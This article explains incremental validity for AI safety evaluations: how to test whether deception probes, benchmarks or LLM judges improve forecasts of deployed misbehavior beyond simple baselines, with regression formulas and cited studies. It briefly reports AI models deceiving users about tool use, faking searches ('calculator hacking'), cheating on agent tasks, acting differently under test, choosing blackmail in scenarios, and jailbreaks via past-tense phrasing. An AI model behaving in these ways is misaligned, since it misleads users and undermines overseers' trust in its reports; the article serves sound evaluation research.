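# Testing whether new signals add predictive value to AI safety evaluations

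## What it means for a signal to add predictive value

Incremental validity is how much a prediction improves when one more measurement is added to existing information. Psychologists have used the term since the 1960s for a standard that tests in hiring, schooling and clinical work should meet. An AI safety evaluation meets the same standard if people can forecast a model's behavior in real use better with its result than with easier-to-collect evidence alone.

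Suppose a team is about to release a new language model and wants to know how often it will deceive users about the tools it has run. The team already has logs from the previous release, which show this kind of deception in, say, 40 of every 100,000 conversations, and the new model's score on a general test of capability. From these, the team can forecast a rate of about 40 per 100,000 again, adjusted slightly up or down if past models deceived more or less as they became more capable. An outside group then offers the team a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal computations and returns a score for deception. Setting it up would take some weeks of engineering, and the team has to decide whether the probe is worth that work.

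A forecast from the old rates and the capability score will be too low for some releases and too high for others. To add predictive value, the probe has to read higher where the forecast was too low and lower where it was too high. High readings on models that deceive a lot are not enough to justify the work, because the old evidence may already identify those models. If the probe's readings are unrelated to the forecast's errors, they won't improve it, however precisely the team measures them.

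*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, tests a new method for forecasting the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in an upcoming model. One of the baselines it compares the method against is the assumption that every rate will stay the same as in the previous model. That assumption takes no effort to apply, yet it was not easy to beat.

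The probe in the example is a signal, meaning any measurement proposed as a predictor of a model's behavior. The behavior it should predict, here the rate of deception after release, is the outcome, which psychologists call the criterion. The old rates and the capability score form the baseline, the easier-to-obtain evidence that a signal has to improve on. In forecasting, a signal's validity is how well it predicts the outcome. Researchers often state validity as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that is 0 when the signal and the outcome have no straight-line relation. Incremental validity is how much the signal improves a forecast that already includes the baseline.

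### Benchmarks, behavioral tests and probes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, so that different models' results can be compared. Capability benchmarks consist of exam questions or programming tasks. Safety benchmarks may, for example, consist of harmful requests and be scored by how often the model complies.

A behavioral test puts a model in a situation and scores what it does. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results, includes a behavioral test for cheating, which Gray Swan calls a benchmark, though the distinction is loose. The test gives agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% in November 2026. This score measures cheating only in those 25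 scenarios. It is useful for forecasting how often the model will cheat on paying customers' jobs only to the extent that test scores correlate with cheating on those jobs.

Probes use a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it passes from one layer to the next as it processes text. To build a probe for deception, researchers record the activations on examples where the model is honest and examples where it is deceptive, then fit a small classifier (often just a weighted sum) that separates the two sets. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes probing as the most commonly proposed technique for detecting deception. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a network's layers hold, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how they later came to be used as safety monitors. Much of their appeal is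 that they need little extra computation, because they reuse numbers the model has already computed, whereas a monitor that reads the output needs a second language model.

A benchmark gives one score per model, while a probe gives one per conversation. A probe can therefore help predict which current conversations are bad, and averaging its scores can help predict how often the next model will misbehave. A probe's ability to identify bad conversations is not evidence that it can also compare model releases.

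### The evaluation gap

Evidence of prediction matters because pre-release tests have a poor reputation for predicting real-world outcomes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Companies and governments still rely partly on such tests in release decisions.

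They attribute part of the problem to the tests themselves. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice test. Testers also can't anticipate every way a system might fail. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Models can also perform worse in a test than in other contexts, and it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use.

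When researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of their more reliable counterparts. A forecaster with only those scores could barely have told the two groups apart, so any signal that separated them, even roughly, would have added predictive value.

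Williams and colleagues similarly conclude that most current evaluations give limited evidence about how often a misbehavior will occur in deployment. They add that many of these tests are meant to show what a model does in situations that almost never arise. Testers pick hard or adversarial prompts for this purpose, and a test can serve it well without predicting how often a misbehavior will occur.

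"Does not reliably predict" is also a statement about tests in general. Particular tests could still predict particular behaviors quite well, and the statement doesn't cover how any of them would compare with a baseline. Answering those questions requires studies of single signals, and psychologists developed methods for such studies long before language models existed.

### Sechrest's proposal

During the 1950s, some testing specialists began to argue that a new test for personnel decisions should improve on the best methods already available. The psychologist Lee Sechrest made this a general requirement in *Incremental Validity* (1963), which proposed that a test for applied use must predict better than the data people already collect routinely. According to the standard account, Hunsley and Meyer's *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (2003), Sechrest's minimum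 baseline was a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. A test that beat chance but not this baseline had no real practical use. Sechrest then suggested a stricter requirement, that a test should also add to what simpler and cheaper tests can predict.

Hunsley and Meyer's review describes an experiment in which six residents in neurology or psychiatry suggested diagnoses for 13 patients, using case histories, physical examinations and medical test results. In half of the cases, they also received the patient's results on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Their diagnoses agreed better with the patients' eventual charts when they had the MMPI results. This was a test of incremental validity because it measured whether the questionnaire improved diagnoses by doctors who already had a good deal of other information.

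Clinical psychologists mostly praised the idea of testing whether a measure adds predictive value, but they rarely did it. In a 1984 review, Howard Garb found only 32 studies that qualified, and many popular tests had never been studied this way. One finding was that judges who had the transcript of an interview did no better when they also had the videotape.

Hiring was the exception, because by 1998 personnel psychologists had enough studies to pool decades of results on which selection methods add predictive value to which others. Hunsley and Meyer find the difference unsurprising. Employers have outcomes that are easy to define, such as whether a new hire does the job well or leaves, and screening applicants costs money, so a better prediction is worth money. AI developers also have money at stake, but clear outcomes are harder for them to get.

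### Predictive and concurrent studies

Testing whether a signal predicts an outcome requires data on both for the same people or models. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) call a study predictive if the outcome is obtained some time after the test, and concurrent if both are obtained at about the same time. Concurrent studies suit cases where one test is meant to replace another. Their example is a multiple-choice spelling test that would replace dictation.

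AI safety has both concurrent and predictive studies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) is concurrent. It compares an automated judge's safety ratings of chatbot replies with 488 ratings from 27 clinicians and finds a correlation of 0.49. This result helps show whether the automated judge can stand in for clinicians, as the spelling test stands in for dictation, but it isn't evidence about which chatbots will later harm their users.

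Williams and colleagues came much closer to running a predictive study. For GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts before looking at the production data used to check them. This still falls a little short of the ideal, because the forecasts used a change they made to the method after the model's release. Their analyses of earlier releases were retrospective, because the outcomes already existed when they made the forecasts.

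Recording a forecast before the outcomes are known matters for two reasons. First, it prevents researchers from adjusting a signal until it fits the outcomes, which they often do without meaning to. Second, users find new uses for a model and the developer rewrites its instructions between the test and the outcome. The results of a predictive study reflect any loss of accuracy these changes cause, while those of a concurrent study do not. Concurrent results are much quicker to get, so they will probably remain most of the evidence. They are a reasonable basis for trying out a signal, but only weak evidence that its forecasts can be trusted.

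### Prediction and construct validity

The word "validity" often refers to a separate question from predictive value, which is whether a test measures what its name says. Psychologists call this construct validity, where a construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, reasoning ability or honesty. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) shows how much the two questions can differ. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Expecting it to answer textbook questions in linear algebra as well is a modest inference that anyone can check. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much larger inference, and no single measurement can settle it.

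A test can give stable results and still fail to measure the intended construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* imagines a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data, so the benchmark measures memory for particular solutions.

A test can also predict well even if no one claims that it measures a construct. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. By the same reasoning, a "deception" probe that actually responds to something else, such as long and evasive answers, could still improve a forecast of deception. The team in the opening example could justifiably use it for a while.

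A signal that predicted well in the past may stop doing so when conditions change. Anne Anastasi, a leading authority on testing at the time, held that it was "pure speculation" to say a test measures anything beyond its criterion. Cronbach and Meehl disagreed, partly on practical grounds. People who use tests have to make predictions about new situations, where no correlation has been measured yet, so they need some idea of why the test works. This argument seems stronger for AI than for psychology, because each model release is to some degree a new situation. If a probe responds to evasive answers, and the next model deceives in short and confident ones, the probe's record on past models is a poor guide to how well it will work on the new one.

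Some doubts about what a benchmark measures matter more for prediction than others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of six leading models on four safety benchmarks, reports that measured safety changes by about 5 to 20 percentage points when the same items are asked as multiple-choice instead of open-ended questions. This makes it risky to treat the score from either format as a model's true rate of safe behavior. But if the format shifted every model's score by the same amount, the models' ranking would stay the same, and so would the scores' correlation with any outcome. Forecasts get worse when the format shifts some models' scores more than others'.

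### Valid signals that add nothing, weak signals that add much

A signal's own correlation with the outcome is a poor guide to how much it will add to a forecast. Suppose a team's baseline correlates 0.60 with the rate of deception after release. One probe correlates 0.54 with that rate and 0.90 with the baseline. It adds nothing, because its overlap with the baseline accounts for all of its correlation with deception (0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54). A second probe correlates only 0.30 with the rate of deception, but it is uncorrelated with the baseline, so adding it raises the forecast's correlation with the outcome from 0.60 to 0.67. The formula behind these figures appears later, with the methods of calculation.

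Hunsley and Meyer give an example in which two predictors each correlate 0.30 with an outcome, about the average size of a relationship in the behavioral sciences. If the predictors are independent of each other, their combined correlation with the outcome is 0.42. They warn that such independence is rare. Measurements of people tend to overlap, so the gains are usually small by the third predictor.

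Measurements of AI models may well overlap more, because a capable model tends to do well on many tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examines how scores on agent-safety benchmarks relate to other behavior once the baseline includes a composite of knowledge tests.

Psychology also has an example of measures that may be valid and still add nothing. Lewis Goldberg compared commercial personality questionnaires with free ones written to measure the same traits. His early results, as Hunsley and Meyer report them, showed no clear incremental validity for the commercial versions, so buyers could have got the same information from the free ones.

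Any claim about a signal's incremental validity therefore has to name both the baseline and the outcome. A developer with the previous release's logs has a stronger baseline than an outside auditor with only public benchmark scores, so the same probe might add nothing for the developer and a good deal for the auditor. A signal's value also varies by outcome. When Scott Lilienfeld compared two MMPI scales for antisocial traits, the newer scale added to the older one for most of his outcomes, but the older scale added to the newer one for several others. Similarly, a probe for deception could improve forecasts of lies about tool use without improving forecasts of sexual content.

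## Choosing the outcome and the baseline

A study of incremental validity starts with the choice of an outcome and a baseline. Researchers should write both down before they see any results, because with enough freedom to change the outcome or weaken the baseline, they could make almost any signal look useful.

### Three kinds of outcome

Studies of AI signals have mostly used three kinds of outcome: how often a misbehavior occurs in real use, how well a model does on a separate test, and whether a model has a behavior that researchers deliberately trained into it.

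Production traffic, meaning the conversations a released model has with its users, gives the outcome closest to what a safety forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues count bad replies per 100,000 of the model's turns, in a window from 7 to 21 days after release. Their data covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it leaves out business accounts, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. The rates also drift while a single model is in service, and for the median category this drift is larger than the change from one model to the next. A production rate therefore supports a claim about one product over one period, and outside researchers usually can't get one.

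Studies mostly use a second test as the outcome. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, for example, compares agent-safety scores with how often models chose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. Anyone who can run the models can collect such an outcome, and it supports the claim that a signal predicts behavior beyond its own test items. But it can be noisy: agreement between the two halves of the blackmail test was only 0.70.

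A second test is also weak evidence about harm in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely on simple pass/fail rates. They warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate (95.1%), but hateful requests were almost three times as common in a public collection of real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about 1 answered request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. These estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests.

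The third kind of outcome comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a particular behavior so that they can check whether a method detects it. Their main advantage is that the researchers know which models have the behavior. Natural deception is much harder to label, because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a model in a fictional scenario may only be playing a deceptive character. Training doesn't fully remove the problem, because a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

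How easy a planted behavior is to detect also depends on how researchers planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched how often the quirks appeared across training methods. One interpretability tool identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's outputs. Training can also damage a model's ability to hold an ordinary conversation. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, compared 11 earlier works and found that none had fully measured this ability, though all had reported how often the planted behavior appeared.

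Success on model organisms is thus evidence that a method can find a behavior someone planted in a particular way, but it doesn't indicate how often the behavior arises naturally. A developer with production logs has little reason to use either of the other outcomes unless the behavior is so rare or well hidden that the logs contain no usable examples.

### The unit of prediction

Researchers also have to choose the unit that gets one score and one outcome. It can be a model, a category of behavior or a single transcript, and the choice can change the result a good deal.

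Williams and colleagues' forecasts correlated 0.91 with the rates that followed, across 60 pairs of a category and a release. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling the same way for rare and common behaviors. The correlation is high partly because the categories' rates differ so much. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the graders found disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 turns and self-harm content in about 4. Any forecast that places the first far above the second will correlate well with the outcome, and the previous model's rates do that. For the nine categories of disallowed content, the published rates of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 correlate at about 0.88 on the same scale. A team that wants to know which behaviors will get worse needs a signal that predicts changes within a category, and a high correlation across categories is hardly any evidence that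 a signal can do this.

The same thing happens with single responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated 0.47 with reference labels overall, but only 0.27 once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts that got poor answers from every model. Using the judge to pick the best of four responses gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have given. A deception monitor could fail similarly if it learned which topics attract deception but couldn't tell a deceptive reply from an honest one on the same topic.

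An average can also hide failures in particular areas. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well 20 models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. It used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.72 overall, but its scores on separate groups of tasks ranged from 0.97 down to 0.49, no better than guessing.

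The unit also determines the sample size. Cacioli had 10,480 answers from 20 models in seven families. A claim about which models have trustworthy confidence rests on those 20 models, however many questions each answered.

### Errors in the grader

Most outcomes need a grader to decide which responses count as bad. The grader is now usually another language model, and the choice of grader can matter a great deal. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They ranked nine systems by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with the one from users' votes. Agreement with the users' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. A signal that predicts one judge's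 ranking could easily fail to predict another's.

Adding a second judge helps less than it would if judges disagreed with humans independently of each other. Three judges from different companies all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected under independence. Some of this overlap is probably due to noise in the votes, since each pair had only one voter. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of these questions, all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38 items, while independence predicts far fewer than one. Difficult items could explain this without a bias shared by the judges, but in either case a new judge can't be assumed to be an independent check.

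For rare behaviors, the biggest problem is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the grader flags. Suppose a model deceives users in 40 of every 100,000 conversations, and the grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest conversations. It flags 36 deceptive conversations and about 100 honest ones, for a measured rate of 136 per 100,000. If the next model deceives twice as often, the measured rate rises by only about a quarter, to 172.

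A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true rate if the grader's error rates are known:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases the grader catches (here 0.9), and specificity is the share of harmless cases it correctly passes (here 0.999). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from human-labeled examples.

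The estimates have to be very precise when the behavior is rare. If the team in the example estimated its false positive rate at 0.08% when it was really 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 62 per 100,000 instead of 40. A few hundred labeled examples of deception would do little to fix this error, because the false positive rate is measured on harmless cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) therefore bases the size of its human checks on the number of harmless cases it needs.

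A grader's errors can also differ between models. Han and Kim found that three of their five judges favored systems from their own provider.

### Criterion contamination

Criterion contamination occurs when the outcome draws on the same information as the signal. The two then agree partly because they overlap, and the signal looks more predictive than it is.

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. They recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each twice in one session. The first interview was about the person's life, including work, relationships, health and plans. The second had ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of major depression, and the number of symptoms was the outcome. Three language models then read the transcript of one interview or the other and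 estimated which of the ten symptoms the person had.

The models' estimates correlated 0.88 to 0.90 with the outcome when the models were given the depression interview, and 0.56 to 0.63 when they were given the life interview. The first result was hardly a prediction, because the depression transcript contained the answers that made up the outcome. Li and colleagues call this a "mirror" evaluation.

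The participants had also filled in the PHQ-9, a separate depression questionnaire. The mirror estimates lost their large advantage on this outcome, correlating 0.50 to 0.54 with it, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 for the estimates from the life interview. One reason is that the interview score itself correlated only 0.58 with the questionnaire, so a model that reproduced that score exactly would have done no better. Even so, the predictions from the life interview were equally good, although it didn't contain the answers to the ten questions. The sample was small, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the comparison is convincing because the people and the models were the same in both conditions.

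The mirror result is still useful as evidence that a language model could replace a second human scorer of the same interview, which Li and colleagues describe as a test of reliability.

An AI evaluation and the outcome it is meant to predict can share content, graders or data. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports its strongest association, 0.72 after adjusting for knowledge scores, between two tests of harmful compliance. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and the other tests whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Both use graders from OpenAI. Replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate from a Gemini grader lowered the association only to 0.67, so the use of OpenAI graders probably explains little of it, but the shared content is harder to rule out as an explanation.

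Cacioli's study uses the same 524 questions for the signal and the outcome. The signal is a screen for whether a model's confidence is trustworthy, and the outcome is how well that confidence separates right from wrong answers. Cacioli calls the outcome a near neighbor of the signal. When the screen used one half of the questions and the outcome used the other, the gap between models that passed and models that failed shrank from 2.8 to 1.8 standard deviations. Splitting the data is an easy precaution, but it can't make the outcome less similar to the signal.

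Contamination is especially harmful in tests of incremental validity. If the signal shares a grader with the outcome but the baseline does not, the resulting artificial agreement will count as a gain. For instance, a probe trained on one judge's labels may learn that judge's mistakes and score higher for reproducing them when the same judge labels the outcome. Williams and colleagues used the same graders for their forecasts, the baseline (the previous model's rates) and the outcome. This makes the comparison between forecast and baseline reasonably fair, but both predict the graders' verdicts, which may differ from the true rates.

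### Rare outcomes

Some of the most important behaviors may never appear in the data. If a behavior occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate. With no events in 100,000 samples, the bound is about 3 in 100,000. A model that has 10 million conversations a day could still misbehave in 300 of them without contradicting that result.

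The bound assumes that the samples resemble future use and that the grader catches every event. If the grader catches only one in five, the bound rises to 0.015%. If nobody has measured how many events it misses, there is no bound. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that, for customer-service-style agents that carry out transactions, no correction can recover the true rate from a judge's reported rate of 0% without independent human labels.

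Williams and colleagues used a more cautious calculation for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed their audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 samples, they could rule out rates above 0.00286%. The simpler calculation would have given about 0.0004%, so the allowance for an imperfect audit made the bound almost seven times higher.

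Very rare behaviors make poor outcomes for testing a signal, even when a few cases turn up. Three events in 100,000 samples are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6 to 9 per 100,000, so most apparent differences between models will be due to chance. A team can instead choose a more common behavior that it has reason to think is related to the rare one, or it can oversample conversations where the rare behavior is likely and correct for the oversampling afterwards. It can also use model organisms, with the limits described above.

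### The ladder of baselines

Once the outcome is settled, the team needs a baseline. The options can be roughly ordered from a prediction that takes no work to a strong alternative method with the same budget as the new signal.

The lowest rung is a constant answer. It should be part of every study, because it exposes scoring rules that reward a predictor for nothing. One such rule is F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe items that get flagged. If a share p of the items is unsafe, a predictor that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its score is:

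F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

R-Judge is a benchmark in which models judge whether 571 records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Its main metric is F1, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* calculates that always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. The model o3-mini correctly judged 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because it averages the shares of safe and unsafe records judged correctly, so any constant answer scores 0.5.

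When a behavior is rare, a baseline that always predicts its absence is highly accurate. For example, if 40 in 100,000 conversations are deceptive, a detector that never reports deception is 99.96% accurate.

The next baseline is the previous model's rate, which is the fair comparison when a team forecasts rates for a new release of an existing product. Williams and colleagues' forecasts did not beat it overall. However, copying old rates forward gives no warning of new misbehaviors, such as the "calculator hacking" introduced by GPT-5.1, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

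General capability is the fair baseline for a signal meant to rank different models, because scores on many tests correlate with it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* measures capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and acknowledges that they don't measure planning or tool use. An agent-safety score could therefore beat this baseline just by measuring skill at agent tasks. Adding a test of that skill would make the baseline harder to beat and more informative.

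The fair baseline for a probe that flags single conversations is a language model prompted to read the transcript. This is a transcript-only baseline, a predictor that uses the evaluated model's text and actions but not its internal activations. It should be given everything in the transcript that the team will have in practice. A developer can usually include the evaluated model's written reasoning, while an outside auditor often has only the visible replies.

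An even easier check is to ask the model about its behavior. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviors, requires that its models not disclose those behaviors when asked directly, because a model that readily does so is trivial to detect. Szablewski and colleagues had a language model look for each quirk in ordinary outputs, and excluded one group of models from their main results because it did moderately well on them. Without that check, a tool that reads activations could have got credit for finding something that was visible in the text.

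The most demanding baseline is more runs of a test the team already has. It is the fair comparison whenever a new signal would cost about as much as those runs, but it's easy to forget because it involves no new idea. Suppose two rounds of an existing test correlate 0.70 with each other, and one round correlates 0.50 with the outcome. Averaging the two rounds removes some of the noise, which raises the correlation with the outcome to 0.54 by a standard formula from psychological testing. A new signal that also raises it to 0.54 adds no more than a second round would.

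### Matching the budgets

A comparison is fair only if the baseline gets similar amounts of labeled data, computing time and tuning effort. Suppose a team trains a probe on 2,000 labeled conversations and compares it with a language model given a one-line prompt and no examples. If the probe does better, its advantage may come more from the labels than from the activations. The team should use the same 2,000 conversations to improve the prompt and choose the threshold for flagging, or to fine-tune the language model.

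Landesberg's study illustrates how much a better setup can improve a baseline. When GPT-5 scored responses one at a time, it gave both responses in a pair the same score 59.8% of the time and achieved 21% of the possible improvement from choosing between them. When it compared the two responses directly, ties fell to 3.9% and it achieved 61% of the possible improvement. A new signal tested against the first setup could have looked valuable only because the judge had a poor format. However, comparing every pair takes more calls as the number of responses grows, and in stricter tests with four responses and a fixed budget, direct comparison did not always perform better.

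## Calculating how much a new signal adds

To measure incremental validity, a team makes two forecasts of the same outcome, one from the baseline alone and one from the baseline plus the signal, and compares their accuracy. Comparing the signal alone with the baseline alone is not enough, because even a weak signal can correct some of the baseline's errors.

### The procedure

The team first divides its cases into a fitting set and a test set. On the fitting set it estimates a baseline equation, usually by linear regression, which picks the values of a and b that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

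outcome = a + b × baseline

On the same cases it then estimates a combined equation:

outcome = a + b × baseline + c × signal

The combined equation needs its own a and b, because the best weight for the baseline usually changes once the signal is added. Finally, the team applies both equations, unchanged, to the test set and compares their errors.

Researchers usually report the comparison as a difference in R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a forecast accounts for. A forecast with an R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and one with an R² of 1 predicts every outcome exactly. The rise in R² from the baseline equation to the combined one is the signal's incremental validity.

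The test set matters because adding a predictor never lowers R² on the data used for fitting, and almost always raises it. In an extreme example from Kline's *Regression Primer*, a model with 99 predictors fitted to 100 cases has an R² of exactly 1, even if the predictors are random numbers. In *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, a commentary on how medical researchers test new markers of disease, Cook (2018) warns that improvements look too large on the data used to build the model.

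A team with only 20 models may not be able to set any aside. It can instead leave out one model at a time, fit both equations on the other 19 and predict the missing one, until it has a test error for all 20. A quicker but weaker safeguard is Wherry's correction from 1931, where N is the number of cases and k the number of predictors:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1) / (N − k − 1)

If a signal raises R² from 0.250 to 0.344 across 20 models, adjusted R² rises from 0.208 to 0.267, so the gain shrinks from 0.094 to 0.058.

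The team should decide in advance to enter the baseline into the equation first. As Hunsley and Meyer explain, any predictive information that the baseline and the signal share is then credited to the baseline, which makes the test strict for the signal. The team should avoid stepwise regression, in which software chooses the predictors by their statistical significance in the sample. Its choices depend so much on chance that some journals ban it, according to the *Regression Primer*.

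### Working from three correlations

With one baseline measure and one signal, the R² of the combined equation depends on just three correlations:

R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

Here r1 is the correlation between the baseline and the outcome, r2 is the correlation between the signal and the outcome, and r12 is the correlation between the baseline and the signal. The baseline alone has an R² of r1². The formula describes only the cases used to calculate the correlations, so it can't replace a test set. But readers can use it to calculate a signal's contribution from the correlations in a published study, without the underlying data.

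Suppose the baseline correlates 0.50 with the rate of deception after release, for an R² of 0.25, and a new probe correlates 0.40 with it. The probe's contribution depends on its overlap with the baseline:

| Correlation between baseline and signal (r12) | R² with both | Gain over 0.25 | Standardized weight on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.344 | 0.094 | 0.31 |
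| 0.50 | 0.280 | 0.030 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.255 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.263 | 0.013 | −0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.308 | 0.058 | −0.77 |

When the two signals are uncorrelated, their contributions add up (0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41). At an overlap of 0.20 the probe still adds a worthwhile amount, at least statistically, while at 0.70 it adds next to nothing. At 0.80 the gain is exactly zero, because the overlap alone would produce the probe's 0.40 correlation with the outcome (0.80 × 0.50).

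Hunsley and Meyer suggest reporting how much of a measure's predictive power it shares with the other measures. The probe alone accounts for 16% of the variation in the outcome. If its correlation with the baseline is 0.20, about 41% of that predictive power is shared with the baseline. If the correlation is 0.70, about 97% is shared. A team might accept a high shared percentage for a probe that takes almost no effort to run, but not for one that takes weeks of engineering.

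### Suppression

When the overlap rises above 0.80, the gain grows again, even though the probe is becoming more like the baseline. At an overlap of 0.90, a probe that added nothing to the baseline would correlate 0.45 with deception (0.90 × 0.50). This probe correlates only 0.40, so the part of its reading that is independent of the baseline must be negatively related to deception. The combined equation therefore gives the probe a negative weight, which in effect subtracts something from the baseline that was making the forecast worse.

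Statisticians call this suppression. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) distinguishes several types. This type, negative suppression, begins when the correlation between the two predictors exceeds the smaller predictor-outcome correlation divided by the larger. In the example, that threshold is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80.

Suppression is easier to understand when the added measure is unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age, so adding age to a model helps it identify unusually high readings. Similarly, suppose a deception test gives long-winded models scores that are too high, and the length of a model's replies is unrelated to how often it deceives users. If length correlates 0.50 with the test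 score, adding it raises R² from 0.25 to 0.33. A team that considered only signals correlated with the outcome would miss this improvement.

Gains from very high overlap are less trustworthy. At an overlap of 0.95, the probe in the table adds 0.058, but if its correlation with deception were 0.45 instead of 0.40, it would add only 0.006. Few AI studies have enough models to tell those two correlations apart. The three correlations also limit each other's possible values, and *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) sets out those limits. With correlations of 0.50 and 0.40, the overlap can't exceed about 0.99, where the formula returns a perfect forecast. A large gain with a negative weight on the signal is therefore worth believing only if it reappears in new data, preferably with an explanation of what the signal is correcting.

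### Partial and semipartial correlation

Studies often report a signal's contribution as a correlation "controlling for" the baseline. This can mean either of two statistics, which answer different questions.

A semipartial correlation removes the baseline from the signal but leaves the outcome as it is:

semipartial = (r2 − r1·r12) / √(1 − r12²)

The square of the semipartial correlation is the gain in R², which measures how much better the forecast gets. For the probe with an overlap of 0.20, the semipartial correlation is 0.31, and its square is the 0.094 in the table. Hunsley and Meyer propose a semipartial correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 as a reasonable contribution from the third predictor in an equation. They based this on typical relationships in the behavioral sciences, so it is at most a rough guide for AI.

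A partial correlation removes the baseline from both the signal and the outcome:

partial = (r2 − r1·r12) / √((1 − r12²)(1 − r1²))

The square of the partial correlation is the share of the baseline's *unexplained* variation that the signal accounts for. For the same probe, the partial correlation is 0.35 and its square is 0.125, so the probe accounts for an eighth of the variation the baseline left unexplained.

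Partial correlation is the natural statistic for testing whether two variables are still related after controlling for a common cause. In the *Regression Primer*'s example, foot length and vocabulary correlate 0.50 among schoolchildren, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Controlling for age reduces the correlation to about 0.04. The same kind of question arises when someone suspects that a safety benchmark only measures capability.

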